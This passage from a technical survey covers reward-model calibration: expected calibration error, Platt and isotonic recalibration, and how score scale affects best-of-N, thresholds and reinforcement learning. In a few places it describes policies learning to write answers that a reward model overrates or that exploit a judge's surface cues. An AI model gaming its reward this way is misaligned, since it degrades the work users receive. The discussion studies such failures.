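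Thies and colleagues probably did exponentiate the scores. They did so for the Plackett-Luce models they trained elsewhere in the paper, and negative probabilities would not fit into bins between 0 and 1. The correlation with accuracy is also evidence of this, because the printed formula would make the ECE depend heavily on each model's arbitrary zero point. But they don't mention exponentiation in the appendix, so we can't be sure which formula they used. If they used the printed one, the reported calibration errors would mean very little.

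### Which models the comparison leaves out

Thies and colleagues evaluated all the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard, but their chart of calibration errors includes only the ten with the lowest ECE. The chart therefore leaves out any model with high accuracy and poor calibration, which would be the clearest evidence that higher accuracy doesn't always mean better calibration. The correlations apparently cover all the models, so they are better evidence than the chart.

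They also excluded two models trained by quantile regression, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2. Quantile regression trains a model to predict points in the distribution of ratings, such as the median. The resulting scores can rank answers, but a gap of 1 between two scores doesn't correspond to a particular preference probability, so putting them into the Plackett-Luce formula would not test the models fairly.

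The exclusion was reasonable, but it removed QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the most accurate classifier in Malik and colleagues' original results. If someone picked it for its accuracy and applied σ to its score gaps, they would get numbers that the model wasn't trained to fit to people's choices.

### Calibration on pairs and on the top choice

Thies and colleagues prove that a reward model can be calibrated when it compares two answers but not when it estimates which of several answers is best, and that the reverse is also possible.

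Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. Half of the raters rank them short, medium, long, and the other half rank them long, medium, short. The raters are then evenly split on every pair, so a Bradley-Terry model should give all three answers the same score, which correctly implies a probability of 0.5 for each pair. But with equal scores, the Plackett-Luce formula gives each answer a one in three chance of being ranked first, although no rater ranks the medium answer first.

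| Answer | Predicted chance of being ranked first | Share of raters who rank it first |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0 |
| Long | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An ECE that pools all three answers would be zero here, because the predictions and the observed shares both average 0.33. The error appears only if the calculation separates the medium answers from the others.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose 80% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 10% rank them B, A, C, and 10% rank them C, A, B. If the model gives the correct probability that each answer is ranked first (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1), then B and C have equal scores, which implies that raters are evenly split between them, but 90% of raters prefer B to C.

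RewardBench 2 can't detect this second kind of error, because its labels identify the correct answer but don't rank the three wrong ones. A low ECE for the top choice therefore doesn't show how well the model compares two wrong answers. Those comparisons matter on hard prompts, where a policy may produce only wrong answers.

### Accuracy and calibration on the original RewardBench

*RewardUQ* (2026) reports accuracy and ECE on the original RewardBench for four ways of adding an uncertainty estimate to a reward model's scores, such as training several heads and measuring how much they disagree. It tests base models of different sizes and includes calibration diagrams for two, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. All four methods had an ECE below 0.1 at both sizes. The smaller model's probabilities clustered around 0.5, and it was slightly overconfident when it was more certain.

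The researchers also ranked the models by a score that combines accuracy with confidence. A preference counts as confident if the uncertainty ranges of the two answers' scores do not overlap. Confident correct preferences raise the ranking score, and confident wrong ones lower it. Gains on this measure diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. If they are right, calibration did not keep up with accuracy, although the ranking score does not measure calibration in the same sense as ECE.

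The low ECEs are not typical of models chosen for accuracy. Before testing on RewardBench, the researchers selected training settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on UltraFeedback validation data. Their results show that reward models selected for calibration can have a fairly low ECE on RewardBench, but most leaderboards give developers no reason to select for it.

### What a benchmark would have to report

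Publishing the raw score of every answer would help most. Stanford AIMS Lab's RewardBench 2 page gives results for individual items, but these show only whether the model was right, with fractions for tied answers. Readers can use them to recalculate accuracy, but not calibration. With raw scores, readers could apply the correct formula and check calibration for both pairs and top choices.

A published calibration error also needs to come with its formula and the event being predicted, because the error for "the correct answer beats this wrong one" differs from the error for "this is the best of four answers". For pairs, *RewardUQ* counts each comparison in both orders so that the preferred answer does not always come first.

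The ECE should come with a Brier score. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.25 has a perfect ECE even though it doesn't distinguish between answers. Its Brier score of 0.1875 is a useful baseline. A model that always gives its top-scoring answer a probability of 1 and the others 0 has a Brier score of half its error rate, so it beats the baseline only if its accuracy is above 62.5%. Classifiers typically have 40% accuracy on Precise Instruction Following, and at that accuracy its Brier score would be 0.30, much worse than the baseline.

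*WildReward* also plots the model's accuracy on pairs whose score gap exceeds a threshold. About half of the pairs had gaps above 0.2, and the model judged 87% of those correctly. Larger gaps therefore go with more reliable preferences, but the plot doesn't show what probability a gap of 0.2 stands for, since tripling both the scores and the threshold would produce the same result.

Results for each domain should include the number of cases in each bin. With 160 predictions spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has 16, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.08 by chance. A difference of a few hundredths between two models on Precise Instruction Following would therefore be weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

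None of these additions would show whether a score gap matches the share of people who prefer one answer to the other. To test that, a benchmark would need several independent votes on each pair and would have to keep the pairs on which people disagree.

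## Can a reward score be converted into a probability of correctness?

A developer can convert reward scores into probabilities of correctness, but only with a set of answers already labelled correct or incorrect. The developer uses the scores and labels to fit a curve that estimates the probability that an answer is correct from its score, then applies the curve to the scores of new answers. Around a hundred labels can be enough for a simple curve. The probabilities hold only for answers similar to the labelled ones, and the curve does not make the reward model better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

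### Three kinds of curve

Platt scaling puts the score r through a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers:

P(correct) = σ(a·r + b).

The slope a sets how quickly the probability rises with the score, and b sets where it crosses 0.5. The developer chooses the values of a and b that make the observed labels most likely. Fitting b corrects for the scores' arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to every score lowers the fitted b by 5a and leaves every probability unchanged.

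When a judge already outputs a probability p, r is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) explains that this choice lets the fit leave p unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0, if p is already calibrated.

The logistic shape is an assumption. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, the guide to a widely used Python library, it works best if the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a bell curve with the same spread. The best values can then be written down directly. If correct answers score m₁ on average, incorrect ones score m₀, both have variance s², and a share π of the answers is correct, then

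a = (m₁ − m₀) / s²,

b = log(π / (1 − π)) − (m₁² − m₀²) / (2s²).

Suppose correct answers score 3 on average, incorrect ones score 1, the standard deviation within each group is 2, and half the answers are correct. Then a = 0.5 and b = −1, so an answer with a score of 4 has a 0.73 probability of being correct. Applying σ directly to the score would give 0.98.

With few labels, every correct answer may score above every incorrect one. A steeper curve then always fits better, and the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes softening the labels to prevent this. With N₊ correct and N₋ incorrect answers, the label for a correct answer becomes (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) instead of 1, and the label for an incorrect one becomes 1 / (N₋ + 2) instead of 0. For 47 correct and 53 incorrect answers, the labels are 0.98 and 0.02.

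Temperature scaling converts a score r into σ(r / T), where T is the only adjustable number. Roitman points out that this is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, but no T can move a probability across 0.5. That makes temperature scaling a poor choice for single Bradley-Terry scores. For example, the Skywork classifier gave an average σ(score) of 0.90 when 47% of answers were correct, and after temperature scaling it would still give every positive score a probability above 0.5. Fixing b at zero is an advantage for the gap between two scores, because swapping the two answers has to turn p into 1 − p, which requires b = 0.

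Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the answers by score and, wherever the share of correct answers falls as the score rises, merges the neighbouring groups and averages them. Suppose five answers, from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so they merge, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can fit a curve of any rising shape, but here it assigns a probability of 1 to the two highest scores based on only two labels. scikit-learn recommends isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 labels, and the logistic curve for small samples.

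### What a rising curve cannot repair

If the fitted slope is positive, none of these curves gives a lower-scoring answer a higher probability than a higher-scoring one. Best-of-N therefore returns the same answer as before, and AUROC does not change, except slightly when isotonic regression gives different scores the same probability.

The Brier score shows how much is left to gain. Roitman splits its expected value into three parts:

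Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − refinement.

Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of correct answers. Refinement measures how far the observed frequency of correct answers at each score lies from π. Recalibration can reduce calibration error to zero, but a strictly increasing recalibration curve doesn't change refinement or uncertainty. If a reward model gives right and wrong answers similar scores, the calibrated probability for all of them is close to π.

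A single curve also cannot remove offsets that differ by prompt. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one question score 6 and 4, while the right and wrong answers to another score 3 and 1. Any rising curve will give the wrong answer to the first question a higher probability than the right answer to the second.

Subtracting each prompt's average score would fix this example, but it would also discard information, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that prompts with higher scores tended to have better answers. Subtraction also fails when every answer to a prompt is wrong, because one of them still scores above the average. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) uses both relative scores and the overall score level in a different task, judging the separate claims that make up multiple-choice options. It fits a logistic regression to features that include each claim's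 standardised score within its question, its rank there and the highest score in the question.

The fit can also include features other than the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) first predicts the label from the judge's score and the length of the answer, then runs isotonic regression on the ranking of those predictions. Adding length improved the ranking, because judges often favour longer answers regardless of quality. The probability then no longer depends on the score alone, so two answers with the same score can get different probabilities, and a short answer can get a higher probability than a long one that scored higher. This method needs enough labels to estimate the effect of each extra feature.

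In Park and colleagues' tests of a process reward model, fixed rules such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression generally failed on the AIME problems.

### WildReward: a calibrated choice between two answers

*WildReward*, which had the lowest fitted ECE in the earlier comparison of classifiers and judges, was trained on feedback from chatbot users instead of paid annotators. A language model read real conversations and sorted the user's reply to each answer into levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit approval, which gave 186,000 labelled answers. The reward model predicts the probabilities that the level exceeds 1, 2 and 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected level on a scale from 1 to 4.

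To test calibration, the researchers used the RM-Bench pairs whose two answers have the same style. They applied Platt scaling to the score margin, fitted the parameters a and b on half the data and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76% on the other half. ArmoRM, apparently fitted in the same way, had an ECE of 8.81%.

*WildReward* defines the margin as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, but it probably uses the absolute value of that difference. A signed margin would make the test meaningless because it is positive exactly when the model is right. It would already contain the label, and a steep enough curve would predict every outcome perfectly. Accuracy for pairs with a signed margin above 0.2 would also have to be 100%, but the paper reports 87%.

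On this reading, the fitted confidence estimates the probability that the higher-scoring answer in a pair is the one RM-Bench labels as chosen. A confidence of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the answer on its own has an 80% chance of being correct, because a policy may write two wrong answers, while every RM-Bench pair includes a chosen one.

The curve may not even apply to the rest of RM-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward scores the chosen answer higher in 78% of the pairs with matching style but only 70% of the hard pairs, where the wrong answer looks more polished. If the score gaps are about as large on the hard pairs, the fitted confidence will be roughly 9 points too high there. For ArmoRM, whose accuracy falls from 72% to 56%, it would be about 16 points too high.

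WildReward's individual scores seem easier to compare across prompts than those of Bradley-Terry models. The researchers pooled 948 answers from different conversations and found that WildReward's scores separated the answers users had accepted from those they had rejected better than the scores of several conventional reward models did. The outcome in this test was user approval, and users can approve of a wrong answer.

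### Three models with the same labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the most direct test of conversion to correctness. They compared three models:

- a decision model, which is a language model with an added layer that reads its internal state and gives a probability to each option in a question, such as "correct" and "incorrect"
- a softmax judge, which is the Qwen3.8-27B judge described earlier, built on the same language model as the decision model and given the same prompt
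- the Skywork classifier with 8 billion parameters.

FuturixAI, the company where both researchers work, built the decision model and released it publicly. The model's added layer was trained on general decision tasks rather than reward-model data.

The researchers split each benchmark's questions in half at random 20 times. For each split, they drew labelled examples from one half, fitted all three models to the same examples and tested them on the other half. The table gives the average Brier scores with 100 labels.

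| Benchmark | Event | Decision model | Softmax judge | Skywork classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | This answer is correct | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.217 |
| JudgeBench | This is the correct answer of two | 0.297 | 0.373 | 0.352 |
| RM-Bench | This is the chosen answer of two | 0.160 | 0.219 | 0.079 |
| RewardBench 2 | This is the best answer of four | 0.214 | 0.215 | 0.153 |

The Brier scores for the last three benchmarks seem to be sums of the squared errors for all options, which doubles the score for pairs, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

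On PPE, using the overall share of correct answers as the predicted probability for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.249. The decision model improved on that by 26%, the classifier by 13% and the softmax judge by 11%. Recalibration worked for all three, with ECEs of 0.058 for the decision model, 0.073 for the classifier (down from 0.455 before fitting) and 0.059 for the softmax judge. The models still differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.81 for the decision model and 0.71 for each of the others.

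Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 1,600 hardly improved the Brier score on PPE, which fell from 0.184 to 0.179 for the decision model and from 0.217 to 0.210 for the classifier. The conversion requires estimating only two numbers, which doesn't take much data. Once they are about right, the remaining error comes from how the scores rank the answers.

To change the ranking, the researchers had to use the model's internal state. They trained a new output layer on the internal state of the ordinary Qwen model, using 1,600 labels. This layer's Brier score on PPE was 0.198, which is better than the softmax judge's but worse than the decision model's.

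### Why the classifier wins on two benchmarks

The event in each row helps explain the classifier's results. According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, PPE's correctness data consist of 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, and an automatic check labels each answer separately. In the test with three models, each prediction was about a single answer. To make such predictions, a classifier trained on pairs has to compare scores across prompts, but its training never fixed the offsets between prompts.

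The task in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 is to identify the better answer to a given prompt. The offsets cancel because the answers share a prompt. The classifier, unlike the decision model, was trained on comparisons of this form, and it had the lowest Brier score in all 20 splits on both benchmarks.

The form of the question does not fully explain the results. JudgeBench also compares two answers to one prompt, yet the decision model beat the classifier in 19 of 20 splits. JudgeBench's wrong answers contain subtle errors, so a larger model that is better at checking facts and reasoning may have an advantage. Within PPE, the classifier separated right from wrong answers better than the decision model did in programming and graduate-level science.

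The choice of event also matters for process reward models. Park and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B overestimated the chance of eventual success. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested this model, but on whether each step was correct, using 16,548 steps labelled by people. After a fit to 100 labelled solutions, the ECE was 0.012. The scores were evidently much easier to convert into probabilities of step correctness than of eventual success, although Agnihotri and Kapoor drew their fitting and test data from the same benchmark and Park and colleagues did not.

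### Carrying a calibration to other subjects

Developers would like to label answers in one subject and use the resulting calibration curve in every other subject. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling to 1,024 mathematics answers from PPE and applied it without changes to PPE's four other subjects. The fit gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56 for the decision model, which lowers an output of 0.9 to 0.85, and a = 0.72 and b = −0.80 for the softmax judge, which lowers 0.9 to 0.69.

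| Subject | Answers correct | Decision model: ECE before | After | Softmax judge: ECE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for the fit) | 36% | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 50% | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39% | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
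| Programming (MBPP+) | 60% | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The curve fitted on mathematics helped the decision model in all four new subjects and hurt the softmax judge in all four. The judge's ECE rose most on instruction following, by 0.10. The curve lowers most of the judge's probabilities, which were probably already too low for that subject.

Outside mathematics, the decision model improves ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. With about 1,000 answers per subject, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.03 by chance, so the smallest of these gains means little by itself. The consistent improvement across subjects is better evidence. The result also comes from a single curve fitted on one subject, and a curve fitted on programming might not have worked as well on other subjects.

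High scores were much more reliable in some subjects than in others. The next table counts the answers that the decision model gave a probability above 0.9 before any fitting.

| Subject | Answers above 0.9, out of 1,024 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 224 | 94% |
| Instruction following | 197 | 91% |
| Mathematics | 128 | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 49 | 76% |
| Programming | 487 | 74% |

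The science figure is based on 49 answers and could be off by 12 points either way. The programming figure is reliable and covers almost half of the programming answers. The researchers' explanation is that a model that reads a program without running it can't identify the unusual input that will make the program fail.

Refitting on 100 programming answers lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on programming from 0.142 to 0.090, but the decision model still had no information about the input that makes a program fail. A developer who wants to accept only programs with a 90% chance of working may find that very few qualify after recalibration. Running tests on the programs would help more than a better calibration curve.

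### The share of correct answers changes the probability

The same score means a lower probability when fewer of the answers are correct. A curve can therefore become inaccurate even within one subject if the questions get harder or the policy gets better. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If half the answers are correct, the odds rise from 1 to 4.5, which is a probability of 0.82. If only 17% are correct, the odds rise from 0.205 to 0.92, which is a probability of 0.48.

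| Share of all answers that are correct | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 17% | 48% |
| 5% | 19% |

In Platt scaling, the share of correct answers enters through b. If nothing else has changed, a developer can correct an old curve without refitting it:

new b = old b + log(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − log(π_old / (1 − π_old)).

When the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 17%, b falls by 1.59. In the earlier example with a = 0.5 and b = −1, this lowers the probability that an answer with a score of 4 is correct from 0.73 to 0.36. The developer only needs to estimate the new share of correct answers, and can do so to within about 7 percentage points by labeling 100 randomly chosen answers.

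"If nothing else has changed" is a strong condition because the judge must still accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and wrong answers to hard questions may be harder to spot. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that their judge's probabilities were too high in a training run on hard problems. They proposed refitting on about a hundred labelled hard answers, which would correct both the slope and the shift.

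### A procedure

1. Name the event. The label decides what the probability means, and the best curve for one event can slope the wrong way for another. LMArena includes a baseline that simply prefers longer answers. On hard prompts, it agreed with people's preferences 60% of the time. In programming, it preferred a correct answer to a wrong one only 31% of the time. A curve from length to preference would rise, while a curve from length to correct programs would fall.

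2. Collect answers from the policy in use, on prompts like the ones it will receive. PPE's labelled answers come from four models released in 2024, so a curve fitted to them may not suit a newer policy. A hundred answers to a hundred prompts are worth more than ten answers to each of ten prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. If users see only the best of 16 answers, the labels should come from those winners. A score of 3 may be ordinary for an easy prompt, but if it is the highest of 16, the prompt was probably hard.

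3. Label the answers by a reference answer, a test or an expert. Errors in the labels end up in the probabilities. If 5% of labels are wrong in each direction, answers that are correct 98% of the time will look as if they are correct 93% of the time. If another language model supplies the labels, the result is the probability that this model approves.

4. Fit the curve on answers that the reward model did not train on. Scores separate right from wrong better on training data than on new data, so, as scikit-learn warns, the fitted probabilities would be too close to 0 and 1. Platt scaling is the sensible default for single scores and temperature scaling for score gaps. Isotonic regression is worth trying with more than 1,000 labels.

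5. Test the curve on labels that it was not fitted to. With few labels, a developer can divide them into ten parts, fit on nine, test on the tenth and rotate, keeping all the answers to one prompt in the same part. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* chooses acceptance thresholds in the same way. It takes the lowest threshold that reaches the target accuracy on nine parts and measures on the tenth how many answers this would accept.

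6. Check each subject separately, and compare the Brier score with that of always stating the share of correct answers. Checking takes more labels than fitting. Confirming to within 6 points that answers given 0.9 are right 90% of the time takes about 100 answers at that level. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics data, one answer in eight scored that high, so a developer would have to label about 800 at random or deliberately sample more high-scoring ones.

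7. Repeat the check whenever the policy, the reward model, the judge's prompt or the mix of questions changes. Roitman warns that scores drift as a policy trains on them, and recommends 50 to 200 fresh labels for a refit. A developer who saves the raw scores can refit the curve without running the reward model again on the old answers.

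## When does miscalibration change the result of using a reward model?

Miscalibration has no effect on best-of-N as long as the scores rank the answers correctly. It can change the result when a developer compares scores with a fixed threshold, averages scores from several models or reports a success rate. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the score gaps matter too, although some training methods cancel part of the error. The published training experiments do not show how much calibration matters by itself, because the better-calibrated reward models also ranked answers better.

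### What each use needs from a score

You can test which properties of the scores a particular use of a reward model depends on by changing all the scores in a known way and seeing whether the result changes.

| Change to the scores | Best-of-N | Ranking answers to different prompts | Accepting scores above a fixed threshold | Averaging with another model, then best-of-N | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
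|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant to all | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Add a different constant for each prompt | Same | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Multiply all by 3 | Same | Same | Changes | Can change | Changes |
| Bend all with one rising curve | Same | Same | Changes | Can change | Changes |

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first column well. The researchers trained judges to assess whether a coding agent had resolved a software issue, and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data. Each judge then picked one of 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max at each of 500 tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67% of these tasks in a single attempt.

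| Successful to failed attempts in training | AUROC | ECE | Tasks solved with best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The worst calibration error is more than four times the best, but the share of tasks solved hardly varies. The ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data probably affects calibration through the base rate. A judge trained on data in which 11% of attempts succeeded will tend to give scores that are far too low for an agent that succeeds 67% of the time.

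When a developer instead accepts answers above a fixed threshold, miscalibration does harm only if it puts an answer on the wrong side of that threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs four times as much as a right answer earns, so that accepting an answer is profitable on average only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. If a judge's stated probability is 0.95 and the true probability is 0.85, accepting the answer is still the right decision. If the stated probability is 0.85 and the true probability is 0.7, the developer accepts answers that lose money on average. The developer can use labelled answers to find the raw score above which accepting is profitable, without estimating a full calibration curve.

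Averaging the scores of several reward models requires the models to share a scale. Suppose one model scores answer A 1 point above answer B, and another scores B 2 points above A when the gap should be 0.4, because all its scores are five times too large. The average of the raw scores favours B, but correcting the second model's scale would make it favour A. The overconfident model gets more weight because of its scale, even if it is no more accurate.

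Averaging σ(score) over many answers can give an accurate success rate even when individual scores are wrong, because the errors can cancel. They didn't cancel in Agnihotri and Kapoor's test of the Skywork classifier, where the reported rate would have been 90% instead of the actual 47%. A comparison between two policies is safer if the error is the same for both, but it won't be if one policy has learned to write answers that the reward model overrates.

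### Reward scale in reinforcement learning

The usual objective for training a policy is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Multiplying every reward by c gives

c · E[r] − β · KL = c · (E[r] − (β/c) · KL),

which has the same best policy as the original rewards with a penalty of β/c. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time, correct answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones, and β = 0.5. The best policy is then correct 65% of the time. If all the scores are three times as large, it is correct 99% of the time, and raising β to 1.5 brings it back to 65%.

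An error that scales all the gaps between scores equally is therefore no worse than a badly chosen β, which developers have to tune anyway. An error that differs between subjects is harder to fix. If the gaps are three times too wide in mathematics but correct in creative writing, no single β suits both, and the policy will move too far from the reference model in mathematics or not far enough in creative writing.

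Group normalisation changes how miscalibration affects training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard form also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer.

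| Rewards of four answers | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

Subtracting the average removes any offset that the answers to a prompt share. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so tripling all the rewards doesn't change the advantages. GRPO applies the KL penalty separately, so the balance between reward and penalty stays the same too.

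The division also removes information about how confident the reward model is that one answer is better than another. In the last row, all four answers are probably correct and the small differences may be noise, but training treats them like the clear differences in the first row. Such groups are common. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, the eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of groups. They used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average but does not divide, so small differences stay small.

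Normalising rewards does not correct a nonlinear distortion in their scale. Three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the third reward is 10 instead of 2, the middle answer's advantage falls to −0.59, and training makes that answer less likely.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) tested errors of scale and offset. The researchers trained 16 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B in two set-ups, with eight different linear corrections inside the reward. The choice of correction made almost no difference to the results. The reward came from measuring code performance, not from a learned reward model, so the experiment doesn't cover the uneven errors that learned models make.

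Some newer methods rely more heavily on the reward values. *DDO-RM* (2026) uses them to set a target probability for every candidate answer, and warns that this makes the method more sensitive to calibration than methods that use only the ranking of two answers. Subtracting the average reward reduces this sensitivity but does not eliminate it.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

If best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark should predict how well it picks answers. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models. A language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, and each reward model picked one. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. Factuality was the most predictive domain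 of RewardBench 2. Ties, the only domain that compares score gaps, was among the less predictive ones, as one would expect if gaps don't matter for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues instead attribute this to the seven benchmarks, none of which tests the skill that Ties requires.

The score was much less useful for predicting the results of training. The same researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for RLHF. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores produced weaker policies, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that did about as well as the DPO version.

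That held only when the reward model and the policy were well matched. Reward models built on Llama's own instruction-tuned model instead of a Tulu model often failed to improve the policy at all, even when they had top scores on the benchmark. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different distributions of prompts. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. That change is equivalent to multiplying the rewards by about 1.5, so a moderate error in the scale of the rewards probably doesn't explain the failures.

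In other work, how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts policy performance depends on how closely the benchmark matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies with 17 reward models, this time using GRPO. Accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' performance, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark.

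Two judges can have nearly the same accuracy but opposite effects on the policies they are used to train. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialised judge. The judges' accuracies differed by less than a point on all three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human preferences. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

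Lai and colleagues blame correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. They used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the reasoning did not match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A policy can learn to write unsympathetic replies with bullet points, and a judge that relies on bullet points will then rank its answers wrongly. The comparison covers only two judges, but recalibration could not repair this kind of failure, because adjusting scores along a rising curve does not change their order.

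### Why the spread of scores matters for training

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, attribute this to low reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers that the policy writes to the same prompt:

variance = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²].

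If the policy's likely answers all have nearly the same score, the training objective is almost flat and the policy improves slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of these scores to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small the gaps between its scores.

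They tested the theory on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM's scores as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the ranking. All the scores were on a common overall scale.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
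| Trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models even worked better than ArmoRM. After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A combination of the two predicted the increase best, at 0.94. These correlations come from very few reward models, and the negative one depends on including a perfectly accurate model that was designed to be ineffective for training.

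High variance in a reward model's scores does not help if the model ranks answers poorly. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was also the least accurate on RewardBench, and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model differed between policies, because variance depends on which answers the policy tends to produce.

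If people are nearly indifferent between a policy's answers, calibrated score gaps should be small, and the low variance will make training slow. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies the variance by c², which speeds up training but makes the implied preference probabilities too extreme and weakens the KL penalty. Overconfidence may therefore look like an advantage in a short run. Razin and colleagues found that in longer runs with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

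### Does calibration error bias the training?

Shum and colleagues argue that a high ECE biases a policy's training. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update to the policy is

E[r · ∇log π],

where r is the judge's score for an answer and ∇log π is the change in the policy's parameters that would make this answer more likely. The ideal update replaces r with c, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shum and colleagues claim that the two updates are equal if the scores are calibrated, so ECE measures how far training goes astray.

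The claim is too strong. Three sets of scores for a policy that is correct 60% of the time show why:

| Score of correct answers | Score of wrong answers | ECE | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Ideal |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | Ideal direction, half the size |

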